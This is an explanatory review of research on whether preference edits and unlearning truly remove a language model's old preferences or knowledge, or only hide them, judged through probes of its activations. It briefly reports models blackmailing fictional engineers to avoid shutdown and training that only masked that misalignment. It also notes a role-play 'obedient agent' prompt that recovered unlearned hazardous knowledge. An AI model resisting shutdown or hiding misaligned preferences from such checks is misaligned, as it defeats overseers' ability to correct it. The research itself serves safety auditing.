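# Reading a language model's old preferences from its activations after fine-tuning

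## Preferences, preference edits and what an edit could leave behind

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Then they fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on a much smaller set of examples chosen to change how it behaves. Some fine-tuning changes tone or format. A preference edit is fine-tuning meant to change which option the model picks when it must choose between two in a prompt. The old preferences are the choices the model made before the edit, and the new preferences are the choices it makes afterwards.

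Even when an edit changes a model's outputs exactly as intended, the outputs don't show what changed inside the model. Researchers studying unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, have often found that the knowledge could still be read from the network after the model stopped stating it. The same might be true of preferences. A model that used to choose $5,000 over a kayak may choose the kayak after an edit but still compute, somewhere in its layers, that the money ranks higher. To check, a researcher needs a number for how strongly the model favoured each option and a method for finding that number in the network's internal state.

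### From choices to utilities

In this literature, a "preference" is a summary of a model's choices and doesn't imply that the model wants or feels anything. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe a widely used way to measure preferences in *Utility Engineering*. They assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from the gift of a kayak to an asteroid impact. They showed the model two outcomes as options A and B, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only the letter A or B as an answer. They collected 20 answers for each pair, ten with the outcomes in each order.

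The order in which two options are listed can change which one a model picks. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. With $10,000 on offer it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as indifference, which the format gives the model no way to state. Averaging over the two orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split.

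Those shares then go into a Thurstonian model, a statistical tool named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each option a mean μ, which serves as the option's utility, and a variance σ², which captures how erratic the choices involving that option are. It treats every choice as a contest between two random draws, one from each option's bell curve, and the higher draw wins. The difference between two independent normal draws is itself normal, with mean μ(a) − μ(b) and variance σ²(a) + σ²(b). The chance of choosing a over b is therefore

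P(a over b) = Φ( [μ(a) − μ(b)] / √[σ²(a) + σ²(b)] )

where Φ, the normal cumulative function, gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. With equal variances this is the classical Thurstone–Mosteller model, as *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes.

Suppose a language model chooses between pairs of these options: ten dollars, a kayak and $5,000. If every variance is fixed at 0.5, the square root equals 1 and drops out. If the model picks the kayak over the ten dollars in 16 of 20 answers (80%), the kayak's utility must be 0.84 higher, because Φ(0.84) ≈ 0.80. If it picks the $5,000 over the kayak in 17 of 20 answers (85%), the utility of the $5,000 must be 1.04 higher than the kayak's. With the utility of the ten dollars set to 0, the kayak has a utility of 0.84 and the $5,000 has a utility of 1.88.

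The utilities were fitted without the remaining pair, but they also predict the choice between $5,000 and ten dollars. Φ(1.88) is 0.97, so the language model should take the $5,000 about 19 times in 20. If it does so only 12 times in 20, no choice of means and variances fits all three pairs, and the preferences are incoherent to that extent. The variances allow the fit some flexibility. Raising the kayak's variance to 1.5 without changing the means moves the two kayak predictions closer to 50%, to 72% and 77%, and leaves the other at 97%.

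Real studies do this by computer and on a larger scale. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs. Mazeika and colleagues queried 8,965 of them, favouring pairs whose utilities looked close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. A smaller set makes it practical to query every pair. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covers all 10,296 pairs among 144 scenarios, ten times each. To test the fit, researchers use the utilities to predict choices on pairs left out of the fitting. For GPT-4o the utilities predicted 92.0% of these held-out choices, compared with 50.3% for a simulated chooser that answered at random. So the utilities summarise a fairly stable pattern of choices, at least in capable models.

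Rankings and correlations are safer to compare before and after an edit than raw utilities, because adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive factor, changes no prediction. Mazeika and colleagues warn that utilities from different models are not perfectly comparable, because each model makes its own assumptions about the present state of the world. For example, a model that already assumes cancer has been cured may assign a low utility to news of the cure. The same caution applies to comparing a model's utilities before and after an edit.

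It is also unclear how far a model's choices between A and B carry over to its other behavior. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the elicitation with 136 to 168 outcomes per domain and uses the term "utility-behavior gap" in its subtitle.

### Reading utilities from activations

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector of numbers, which each layer of the model adjusts in turn. These vectors are the activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

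No single one of those 4,096 numbers is likely to be the utility. A linear probe looks for it in a weighted sum of them. The researcher runs n options through the model, saves the activations at one layer and one token position, and stacks them as the rows of a matrix A. The utilities of the same options go into a list y. Ridge regression, a common way to fit such a probe, picks the weights w that minimise the squared error |Aw − y|² plus a penalty λ|w|². The solution is

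w = (A'A + λI)⁻¹A'y

where A' is A with its rows and columns swapped, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a positive number that the researcher sets. The penalty is essential here. With 500 options and 4,096 weights, A'A has no inverse, and infinitely many weightings will typically reproduce y perfectly. They would reproduce a list of random numbers just as well. A positive λ singles out one solution and keeps its weights small. Even then, only success on options outside the fit counts as evidence of anything.

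The weights also define a direction in activation space, and an option's predicted utility depends on how far its activation lies along that direction. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, compares the predicted utility to a price tag, since scoring the difference between two options is the same as reading a tag off each and subtracting. A richer readout could compare the options in more complicated ways but would be harder to interpret. *What Do Llamas Really Think?* (2023), which introduces an early probe for pairwise preferences, keeps the probe linear for that reason. A sufficiently powerful probe could also work out the preference itself from an option's description, so its success would not show whether the model had already done so.

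Probe results can also be fragile. Kirin initially reported that a linear probe picked the human-preferred reply in 84.5% of pairs, but a repeat measurement with the same model and data gave about 61%.

The main early result on a model's own preferences is again from Mazeika and colleagues. They showed the model one outcome at a time and trained probes to predict a Thurstonian mean and variance from its activations, using the same choice data as before. In the smallest models, the probes predicted choices barely better than chance. In larger ones, up to Llama-3.3-70B, their accuracy approached that of the directly fitted utilities, and the error fell in deeper layers. This suggests that a large model's activations represent its utilities in a simple form, but a probe alone cannot show whether the model uses them when it chooses.

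### An edit towards a citizen assembly

In the same paper, Mazeika and colleagues edit a model's preferences, which they call utility control. Their target was the collective preference of a simulated citizen assembly, a body of ordinary people selected by lot to deliberate on public questions. For each question they drew six profiles from US Census data, with details such as age, occupation, income and state, and added a political party at random. They then had Llama-3.3-70B vote as each citizen. If four of the six preferred the first outcome, the target probability for that outcome was two thirds.

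They built 12,746 questions from 373 outcomes in this way, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,196 of them for two passes, and kept 2,550 for testing. The training objective had two parts. One pushed the model's probabilities for "A" and "B" towards the assembly's vote shares. The other penalised the squared distance between the edited model's activations and the original model's, at every layer, on ordinary instruction-following text. They also froze the output projection, the final step that turns activations into probabilities for words.

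Agreement with the assembly's majority on the test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The paper also reports what it calls utility maximisation, which is how often the model's free answer to an open-ended question, such as which painting it would save from a fire, was the option with the highest utility. That share fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. The paper takes this as a sign that the edited model still uses its utilities, but the evidence seems weak because more than half of the answers missed the top option both before and after the edit.

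The paper does not check whether the old utilities remain in the edited model. All its results for that model concern choices, and it reports no probe of the model's activations for either the old or the new utilities. It already includes probes fitted to the original Llama-3.1-8B, so the comparison would have taken little extra work. It does show that the edited model's new choices extend to questions outside the training set.

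The activation penalty pulls the network towards its old state on general text, which could help old preferences survive, although it does not act on the preference questions themselves. The edit was also fairly mild, since the original model already agreed with the assembly on nearly three quarters of the test questions. The accuracies before and after the edit imply that between 17% and 36% of the answers changed. With that much overlap, a probe for the old utilities could score well by detecting only the new ones.

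### Four things an edit could do inside the model

In the earlier example with three options, the old utilities were 0 for the ten dollars, 0.84 for the kayak and 1.88 for the $5,000. Before the edit, a probe with weights w reads these utilities from the activations. The edit then trains the model to rank the kayak first. At least four different internal changes would produce the same new choices.

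The edit could block the old preferences by changing later layers so that the answer no longer depends on them. The $5,000 would still score 1.88 along w in the middle layers, so a frozen probe, fitted before the edit and applied unchanged, would still return the old utilities.

The edit could preserve the old utilities but encode them along a different direction in the activations. The original probe's weights w would then return noise, but a new probe trained on the edited model to predict the old utilities might recover them.

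Fine-tuning could reuse the same evaluative direction. The kayak would now score 1.88 along w and the $5,000 would score 0.84, while the later layers would still choose whatever scores highest. This seems like a simple solution, since training would not have to build a new route from evaluation to answer. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. It found that in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, a task's reading along a direction that predicts the model's utilities changes when the model's evaluation of that task changes.

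The edit could also remove the old preferences, so that no direction in the activations carries information about the old utilities beyond what anyone could guess from the text of the options and the new preferences.

Blocking is suppression because the old preferences no longer reach the output but stay encoded in a form that could drive choices again. Moving is also suppression if the rest of the network could still act on the moved code. Re-use and removal are both replacement because the new preferences have taken over the old ones' role in choice.

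Most of the difficulty lies in the proviso about moving. The old utilities might survive only as information, perhaps as part of what the network has learned about how people or other models tend to choose, without affecting its own answers. A probe would then find them even though the new preferences had fully replaced them in the network's choices. An edit that exactly reversed the old ranking would create a worse problem. Any direction that carries the new utilities would also carry the old ordering with its sign flipped, so a refitted probe could recover the old ranking from a network that had kept no separate trace of it. An edit could also block the old preference for some options and overwrite it for others.

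Whether an edit suppresses a preference or replaces it matters because a suppressed preference might come back. An edit uses a limited range of prompts, so suppression that works on those prompts may fail on unfamiliar ones, or later training may undo it. A replaced preference is no longer there to return, although the new one can still generalise badly.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes for the Anthropic team that studies the internals of the Claude models, and says the team does this work partly to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. The research round-up *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of May and June* describes a case in which training suppressed the measured behaviour without reducing misalignment on held-out audits. The training used scenarios similar to those in earlier tests, where models had blackmailed fictional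 engineers to avoid shutdown.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AI made it less aligned in settings close to those documents. The effect tended to disappear after later reasoning training and did not carry over to more realistic tests. Results like these are compatible with training having suppressed the old preference, but they don't establish it, because training could also have replaced the preference only for prompts that resemble the training examples.

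## What unlearning studies found in the activations

Developers sometimes want to remove knowledge from a trained model because it is private, copyrighted or useful for making weapons. Retraining a large model from scratch without that text would work but is too expensive, so unlearning methods fine-tune the existing model instead. The text to be unlearned is called the forget set, and the rest of the training text is the retain set. Developers usually test unlearning by checking whether the model still answers questions about the forget set correctly.

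*Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023), by Patil, Hase and Bansal, used the logit lens, which multiplies the activations at a middle layer by the model's final output matrix, skipping the layers in between, to get a ranking of possible next words. After an edit meant to delete a fact, the deleted answer ("Spain" in one example) often rose to the top of the ranking in the middle layers and then dropped out before the last layer.

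### Early probes with opposite results

Also in 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to forget Harry Potter by training it on text in which generic content replaced the names and terms specific to the books. They devised a metric in which GPT-4 grades how familiar a model seems with the books when it continues a passage, and the unlearned model scored 77% below the original.

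Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, then probed the unlearned model. They had GPT-4 write 1,239 trivia questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. At every layer of both the unlearned model and the original Llama-2, they fitted a linear probe to the last token's activations to predict the right answer. When the wrong answers were implausible, the probes did equally well on both models. When the wrong answers were plausible, the probes did noticeably worse on the unlearned model, though the gap was fairly small. In both cases, the probes were more accurate than Llama-2's own answers. A second kind of probe, fitted without labels, gave similar results on the questions with implausible wrong answers, but its accuracy on the unlearned model varied erratically from layer to layer.

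This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it looks, because most of the knowledge wasn't hidden. When Lynch and colleagues asked the unlearned model the trivia questions directly, it did slightly better than the original on short-answer questions and nearly as well when choosing between two options. The fine-tuning seems to have taught the model little beyond avoiding the books' vocabulary when continuing a story. It is also unclear how well the same probes would have done on a model that had never been trained on the books, especially on questions with implausible wrong answers.

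In *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later tried to extract knowledge from the same model by perturbing its activations. On 35 questions, this raised the overlap with the correct answers from 0.57 to 0.65. A prompt telling the model to play an absolutely obedient agent, which required no access to the activations, raised it to 0.78.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), by Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues, introduced a set of four-option questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, along with an unlearning method now called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). RMU pushes the model's activations on hazardous text, at a chosen layer, towards a fixed random vector. It also penalises the squared distance between the new and original activations on ordinary text from Wikipedia. Training changes only three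 neighbouring layers. RMU reduced the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%.

Li and colleagues then fitted a four-way linear probe at every layer on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. The probes did barely better than chance. The researchers concluded that the method had changed the model substantially and had not merely masked the information.

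A null result from such a small probe doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The biology set has fewer than 1,300 questions, so the probe was trained on only about 640 examples, each a vector of 4,096 numbers. RMU also makes the knowledge harder to find. In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai report that RMU floods the activations with junk when hazardous text appears, and that removing a single direction from the activations restored much, but not all, of the lost knowledge. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* repeats the experiment on Llama-3-8B, where accuracy rose from 28.0% to 53.9%, compared with 73.2% for the original model. Removing random directions had no such effect. However, in a small sample of the newly correct answers, only 40% came with reasoning that supported them.

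### A decoder at every layer

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues ran the most thorough search for leftover knowledge so far in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (September 2026). They replaced the four-way probe with one that can write out an answer.

They start from an unlearned model and copy its output matrix. They attach the copy to some earlier layer ℓ and train it, leaving the rest of the model alone, to predict each token of the correct answer from the activations at that layer. In symbols, they choose the matrix W that minimises

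−Σ log P_W( aₜ | R(q, a₁ … aₜ₋₁) )

where q is the question, aₜ is the t-th token of the answer, and R is the activation vector at layer ℓ after the model has read the question and the answer so far. The training data are 80% of the question–answer pairs in the forget set. Training runs for at most 50 passes and stops early if three passes bring no improvement. The decoder then answers the remaining 20% of the questions by itself. The procedure starts over for each layer and each unlearning method.

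Reisizadeh and colleagues call this a generative probe and contrast it with the linear probes of the WMDP paper. The difference is smaller than the names suggest, because the decoder is also linear, with each token's score a weighted sum of the activations. But the decoder has a set of weights for every token in the vocabulary, where the WMDP probes have four sets, and its weights start out able to turn activations into words. It also works one token at a time, and the model recomputes the activations after each one. In its favor, they argue that a multiple-choice score can collapse when unlearning only scrambles the ranking of four letters at one position and leaves intact everything needed to write out the answer.

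The drawback is that the decoder is large enough to learn a good deal from its own training data. For Llama-2-7B, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096 numbers per activation vector, the decoder has about 131 million trainable weights.

They ran the decoders on three benchmarks:

- TOFU has 400 question–answer pairs about 20 invented authors in its forget set. The model is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and a separate language model checks whether each generated answer implies the correct one.
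- MUSE-News consists of BBC articles published after August 2023, too late for Llama-2-7B to have met them in its original training. One task is to continue 100 articles word for word, and the other is to answer 100 short questions about them. Both scores measure overlap with the true text, out of 100.
- WMDP-Bio is the hazardous biology set, rewritten as open questions for Zephyr-7B. A language model grades how much hazardous content each answer gives away.

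The unlearning methods included RMU and negative preference optimisation (NPO). NPO lowers the probability of the forget-set answers relative to the original model. The word "preference" in its name comes from methods for training on human preference data and does not refer to a model's own choices. SimNPO is a simpler variant of NPO, SAM and SURE are meant to make unlearning more robust, and GradDiff trains the model to do worse on the forget set and well on the retain set.

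On TOFU, nearly every unlearned model leaked more through the decoders than through its own answers. On MUSE-News, the models unlearned with NPO, SURE and SAM reproduced almost none of the articles' text, scoring 0.3, 0.0 and 0.0, but decoders at several layers still recovered significant stretches of it. On the short questions, decoders in the last few layers scored higher than the models' own answers for every method.

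On WMDP-Bio, RMU had the best (lowest) multiple-choice score of the methods compared (31.2%, against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO), and it had passed the linear probes in the WMDP paper. But it leaked substantially more to the generative decoders than the other two did.

The paper plots these results as curves across the layers and doesn't list the values, so it is hard to say how large the leaks were. On MUSE-News, its table gives verbatim leakage scores of 22.5 for GradDiff and 13.9 for SimNPO, although Reisizadeh and colleagues write that all methods reach near zero. On the short questions, the scores ran from 38.7 to 53.4, compared with 63.7 before unlearning. So on MUSE-News, only three methods produced nearly clean outputs while information still leaked from the activations, and only on the verbatim task. The contrast is clearer on WMDP-Bio, where GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO scored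 close to zero at the output but the decoders still recovered substantial hazardous content.

In one example of a leak, from MUSE-News, the question is what year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John and David Furnish's stag party, according to John. The correct answer is 2005. The model unlearned with NPO answers 2004, but a decoder at its layer 28, three layers before the last, gives 2005. The SimNPO model answers 2000 and the SAM model answers 2001, but the decoder gives 2005 for both.

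The question is a poor one for this purpose because a model that had never seen the BBC article could work out the year of the stag party from the year of the ceremony. John and Furnish's civil partnership in December 2005 was widely reported, and Llama-2 very probably saw that fact in its original training. *MUSE* (2024) used GPT-4 to write its questions, with a prompt that explicitly ruled out those answerable from common knowledge alone, but this one was still included.

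### How an output can ignore what the activations contain

Reisizadeh and colleagues also use a simple fact about the last step of a language model to prove a theorem about how its output and activations can diverge.

At that step the model has an activation vector R. It multiplies R by the output matrix W, which has one row per token, and adds a fixed vector b to get a score for each token, V = WR + b. The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities:

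P(token i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

Adding the same number to every score changes no probability, because the extra factor cancels between the numerator and denominator. If every entry of Wv is the same for some direction v, then moving R along v shifts all the scores equally and leaves the output unchanged. Anything the model encodes in R's position along v therefore can't be detected from the output.

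A case with two dimensions and three tokens shows this in full. Let the first number in R be 1 whenever the answer is a year. Let the second number be +1 if the correct year is 2005 and −1 if it is 2004, and set b to zero. Here is an output matrix before and after a hypothetical round of unlearning:

```
              before          after
"2004"      [ 2  −1 ]       [ 2   1 ]
"2005"      [ 2   1 ]       [ 2   1 ]
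"yes"       [ 0   0 ]       [ 0   1 ]
```

For a question whose answer is 2005, R = (1, 1). The old matrix gives the scores (1, 3, 0), so the model answers "2005" with probability 84% and "2004" with probability 11%. For a question whose answer is 2004, R = (1, −1), the scores are (3, 1, 0), and the two probabilities swap.

With the new matrix, the first question gets the scores (3, 3, 1) and the second gets (1, 1, −1). These differ by 2 in every entry, so the softmax gives both questions the same probabilities, 47% for "2004", 47% for "2005" and 6% for "yes". The output no longer distinguishes the two questions, although R hasn't changed. A probe with weights (0, 1) still reads +1 for one and −1 for the other. Putting the old matrix back restores the 84%.

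Real matrices will not be so exact, and the theorem allows for that. It calls v ε-insensitive if, after subtracting the best constant λ, no entry of Wv is larger than ε in size:

Δ(v) = min over λ of maxᵢ |(Wv)ᵢ − λ| ≤ ε

If the second column of the new matrix were (1, 1.1, 1) instead of (1, 1, 1), the best constant would be 1.05 and ε would be 0.05. The model's answers would then slightly reflect its knowledge, with a 49% probability of answering "2005" when that is correct and 44% when it isn't.

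To state the general result, the theorem writes the activation as

R = r₀ + (μ_S + ζ)v + ξ

Here S is the sensitive content, such as the correct answer, and r₀ is the average activation. The number μ_S is the average position along v for a given S, ζ is noise with variance τ² around that position, and ξ is the remaining part of the activation, at right angles to v. The theorem bounds two amounts of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

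The first bound is a floor on how much the activations reveal about S:

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

N is the entropy power of μ_S, which equals its variance when μ_S is Gaussian. The proof projects R onto v, which leaves μ_S + ζ. A projection can't add information, so R contains at least as much information about S as μ_S + ζ does. The formula then follows from a standard inequality for sums of independent quantities. For a Gaussian μ_S with variance 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the lower bound is about 1.16 bits.

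The second bound is a ceiling on how much the next token Z reveals about S once the context C is known:

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

Changing the content from s to s′ shifts the scores by (μ_s − μ_s′)Wv. The constant part of that shift cancels in the softmax, and the rest moves no score by more than ε|μ_s − μ_s′|. The output probabilities change by at most half the square of that bound, and averaging over pairs of contents gives the variance. For the matrix with ε = 0.05, the upper bound is 0.0025 in natural units, or 0.0036 bits. By comparison, knowing which of two equally likely years is correct provides one bit of information.

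W appears only in the upper bound. The layers below determine the lower bound, so ε can shrink to zero without changing it. A preference edit that blocks the old utilities late in the network could work this way.

The formal version requires ζ and ξ to be independent of the prompt, but the text so far completely determines a language model's activations, so there is no such independent noise. The floor also drops to zero when S takes discrete values, as a year does, because the entropy power of a discrete quantity is zero. A utility varies continuously and would suit the formula better. The three-token example doesn't need independent noise or a continuous S, and the geometry behind it is sound.

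A bigger limit is that the theorem shows what is possible, not what training does. Reisizadeh and colleagues write that current methods suppress knowledge primarily by making the decoder insensitive, but they report no measurement of W before and after unlearning that would show this, and some evidence suggests otherwise. The theorem counts only the final output matrix as the decoder. In the stag-party example, the year was readable at layer 28 but not at the output at layer 31, so the layers in between, which the theorem doesn't cover, may well have hidden it. RMU, as the WMDP paper describes it, doesn't change the output matrix, and Mazeika and colleagues froze that matrix in their citizen-assembly edit. Such edits could still hide old utilities by moving them into directions that already have no effect on W's output, or by stopping them at an earlier layer.

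### Training against the probe

If decoders can find leftover knowledge, an unlearning method can train against them. Reisizadeh and colleagues call their version PARS (probe-adversarial representation suppression). It alternates between two goals. Decoders at four layers learn to extract the forget set as well as they can, and the model then changes so as to make them fail. The model minimises

L_forget + α L_retain − β L_probe

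where L_forget is the NPO objective, L_retain is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and L_probe is the average loss of the best available decoders. The minus sign rewards the model when the decoders do badly, and α and β set the balance. PARS adds about two hours of training to a run that takes one or two, and it needs 15% to 50% more graphics memory.

The main evidence for it is a relearning test. Reisizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set and measured recall again. On MUSE-News the scores were:

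| Method | Verbatim recall, before → after | Short questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 22.5 → 73.2 | 53.4 → 57.1 |
| NPO | 0.3 → 41.5 | 41.3 → 50.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 → 78.9 | 47.1 → 52.7 |
| SURE | 0.0 → 39.5 | 38.7 → 49.5 |
| SAM | 0.0 → 41.3 | 42.3 → 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 → 26.8 | 40.1 → 45.3 |

Before unlearning, the model scored 56.3 on verbatim recall and 63.7 on the short questions. PARS held up best on both, with a large advantage on verbatim recall. This result suggests that the information the decoders found was related to how quickly the text returned.

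The paper's introduction overstates these results. It reports improvements over SAM after relearning of 61% for verbatim recall and 19% for the short questions, while the table gives 35% and 10%. It describes forgetting on TOFU as perfect, but PARS scores 13.0 there, about half of the original model's 26.7. It also reports an 82.7% reduction in how often the right answer appears among 64 random samples, but in the table that score falls from 84.3 to 73.7, a reduction of 13%. After relearning on TOFU, PARS and plain NPO both score 20.4.

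The table also shows that relearning can add new knowledge as well as bring back old knowledge. After 75 steps of retraining, the models unlearned with GradDiff and SimNPO score 73.2 and 78.9 on reciting the articles, higher than the original model's 56.3. At least part of that recall must come from the retraining itself, and there is no way to tell how much of the NPO model's 41.5 does too.

It is also unclear whether PARS erases the text or only hides it from one kind of decoder. It was tested with the same kind of decoder it trained against, and RMU had already shown that a method can pass one probe and fail another. PARS may overshoot, too. A membership test, which measures how improbable a text's least expected words are under the model, gives −1.8 for the original TOFU model, between −3.1 and −6.3 for the other unlearning methods, and −104.6 for PARS. The paper counts this as a success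 because lower means less memorised. But a model that had never seen the text would hardly assign it such a low probability, so PARS seems to make the model avoid the text rather than just forget it.

### The missing control

Reisizadeh and colleagues' only reference is the original model, which had trained on both the forget set and the retain set. They didn't probe a model that had never seen the forget set, so they can't tell how a model without that knowledge would look when probed.

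Without that control, a decoder's score reflects both what the unlearned model kept and what the decoder learned in its own training. The decoder trains on 80% of the forget set, so it learns what kind of answer the questions call for and which names and topics recur. On TOFU it may learn more, because the 400 pairs concern only 20 authors and the paper doesn't mention keeping each author's pairs together when splitting the data. If the split was random, most held-out questions are about an author for whom the decoder has seen other answers.

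Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that this worry is realistic. They used Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, which therefore could not have known anything about TOFU's invented authors. Fine-tuning it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about them still significantly raised its accuracy on other TOFU questions. The questions evidently contain enough regularities for a model to guess from.

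They make a similar point with a rough calculation about adversarial prompts, which are strings of tokens that an attacker optimises to bring back unlearned answers. A string of 100 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits, and storing the correct option for 55% of the WMDP biology questions takes about 1,430 bits. One such attack achieved roughly that accuracy, so the string could in principle contain the answers itself. A decoder with 131 million weights has far more room, but testing it on held-out questions prevents it from simply memorising the test answers.

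An experiment on image classifiers shows how much the interpretation of a probe's accuracy can depend on the control. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) made networks forget airplanes, one of ten image classes, and then fitted linear probes to the last hidden layer using the original labels. The probe on the original network recognised airplanes 98.2% of the time. With a network retrained without any airplanes, the figure was still 45.1%, compared with about 10% for guessing. Features learned from the other images were evidently enough to identify many of the airplanes.

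The unlearning methods differ widely when compared with that baseline. Under a method called SCRUB, the probe reached 46.0%, which is about what a network that never saw an airplane would give, though it would look like a serious leak without the retrained network for comparison. Under three others, called Amnesiac, SSD and POUR-P, the probe reached 74.7%, 70.2% and 83.4%, so those networks did retain something, although none of them ever labelled an image as an airplane. SCRUB's probe result doesn't establish that its unlearning was complete, because a separate measure of how similar two networks' representations are put its network well outside the range of the retrained ones.

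Language models may show the same pattern. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's activations on forget-set questions before it learned the material, after it learned it, and after unlearning. Unlearning changed the activations but did not return them to what they were before learning. Activations can differ from those of a model never trained on the material without containing the forgotten answers, so a probe is still needed to test for them.

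MUSE-News already includes this control, a second Llama-2-7B trained only on the retain set (*Unilogit*, 2025). If the decoders recovered as much from that model as from the NPO one, the apparent leak would come from the decoders themselves. If they recovered much less, the difference would be knowledge that NPO had failed to remove. For TOFU, fine-tuning the small model on the other 180 authors would produce an equivalent control. WMDP-Bio is harder because the model learned the hazardous knowledge in its original training, and there is no Zephyr-7B trained without it. A retrained model is therefore less likely to resolve the finding that RMU leaks to a generative decoder than the other two findings.

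## How to test for a leftover preference

Unlearning researchers can choose facts very hard to guess, such as the birthplaces of TOFU's invented authors. If a probe finds one of these birthplaces in an unlearned model, that fact probably survived from the training the model was supposed to forget.

Most preferences are fairly easy to guess from the tasks themselves. Suppose a model ranked harmful tasks last before an edit and ranks them first afterwards. Someone who has never used either version could put ransomware near the bottom of the list and banana bread near the top, and come close to the old utilities. The edited model's activations contain the same information, because the model has to represent what a task involves in order to do it. A probe refitted on those activations to predict the old utilities could therefore reconstruct the old ranking even if the edit had left no trace of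 it.

A test for a leftover preference should measure residual decodability, which is how much better the edited model's activations predict the old preferences than the option text and new preferences together do.

### Frozen and refitted probes

A frozen probe, fitted on the original model and applied unchanged, tests whether the old code is still where it was. A refitted probe tests whether any weighted sum of the edited model's activations gives the old utilities. The four internal changes described earlier should affect the two probes differently:

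| What the edit did to the old utilities | Frozen probe reads | Refitted probe can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked them in later layers | The old utilities | The old utilities |
| Moved them to another direction | Mostly noise | The old utilities |
| Reused their direction for the new utilities | The new utilities | What the text and the new preferences give away |
| Removed them | Mostly noise | What the text and the new preferences give away |

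Testing with a frozen probe alone can't show whether fine-tuning removed a preference or moved it to a different direction in the activations. For example, an activation might consist of two numbers, the first an option's utility and the second something unrelated, such as the length of its description. If fine-tuning rotates this plane by 90 degrees, the utility ends up in the second number. The frozen probe, with weights (1, 0), now outputs the length with its sign flipped, while a refitted probe with weights (0, 1) recovers the utility fully. If the activations vary equally in every direction, rotating the utility's direction by an angle θ multiplies the frozen probe's correlation by cos θ, so the correlation falls by 13% at 30 degrees and by half at 60 degrees.

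A uniform shift, which adds the same vector to every activation, changes all the predicted utilities by the same amount. This can make a probe with a fixed yes-or-no threshold inaccurate, but it doesn't affect rankings or correlations.

There is a theoretical reason to expect such changes of coordinates. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that if two models give identical output scores on every input, their final-layer activations differ only by an affine map (an invertible linear map plus a shift). The proof assumes that the activations span the whole space and that the output matrix has full rank. If g maps the first model's activations to the second's, a probe f trained on the first must become f∘g⁻¹ on the second to give every input the same score. A frozen probe isn't adjusted this way, so its failure is weak evidence that the model lost anything.

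Leask and Al Moubayed, in work for the MATS research programme, found signs of this in real models. In some cases, simple transformations of parts of the activation space partly explain why a probe fitted on a base model does badly on the fine-tuned version. They also rewrote probe directions as weighted sums of as few as ten of a model's own activations without losing performance, and the rewritten probes are invariant to affine changes. For example, if fine-tuning only rotated the activations, a researcher could run the same ten inputs through the fine-tuned model and add up their new activations with the old weights. The resulting direction would have rotated in the same way as the activations.

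Frozen probes can also still work after a fair amount of rotation. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model made by distillation (fine-tuning on text written by a stronger model). In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. But on the main test set, the change in the probes' AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores above a random safe one, was only between −0.011 and +0.027.

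Tsatsos also fitted a new probe on each successor. The new probe's score is a better comparison than the base model's score because it measures how well a probe can do on the successor. On the distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B, the frozen probe scored 0.897, which is 0.011 below the base model's score of 0.908 but 0.033 below the refitted probe's score of 0.930.

The size of the rotation poorly predicted how much frozen probes would degrade. For the distilled models, the angles predicted that the probes would keep 82% to 86% of the available separation between safe and unsafe prompts, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. Thirty-eight control directions unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", mostly rotated by comparable amounts. So rotation of a utility direction would not show that an edit had affected preferences in particular. None of this training was designed to reverse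 what the probes measured, whereas a preference edit might be.

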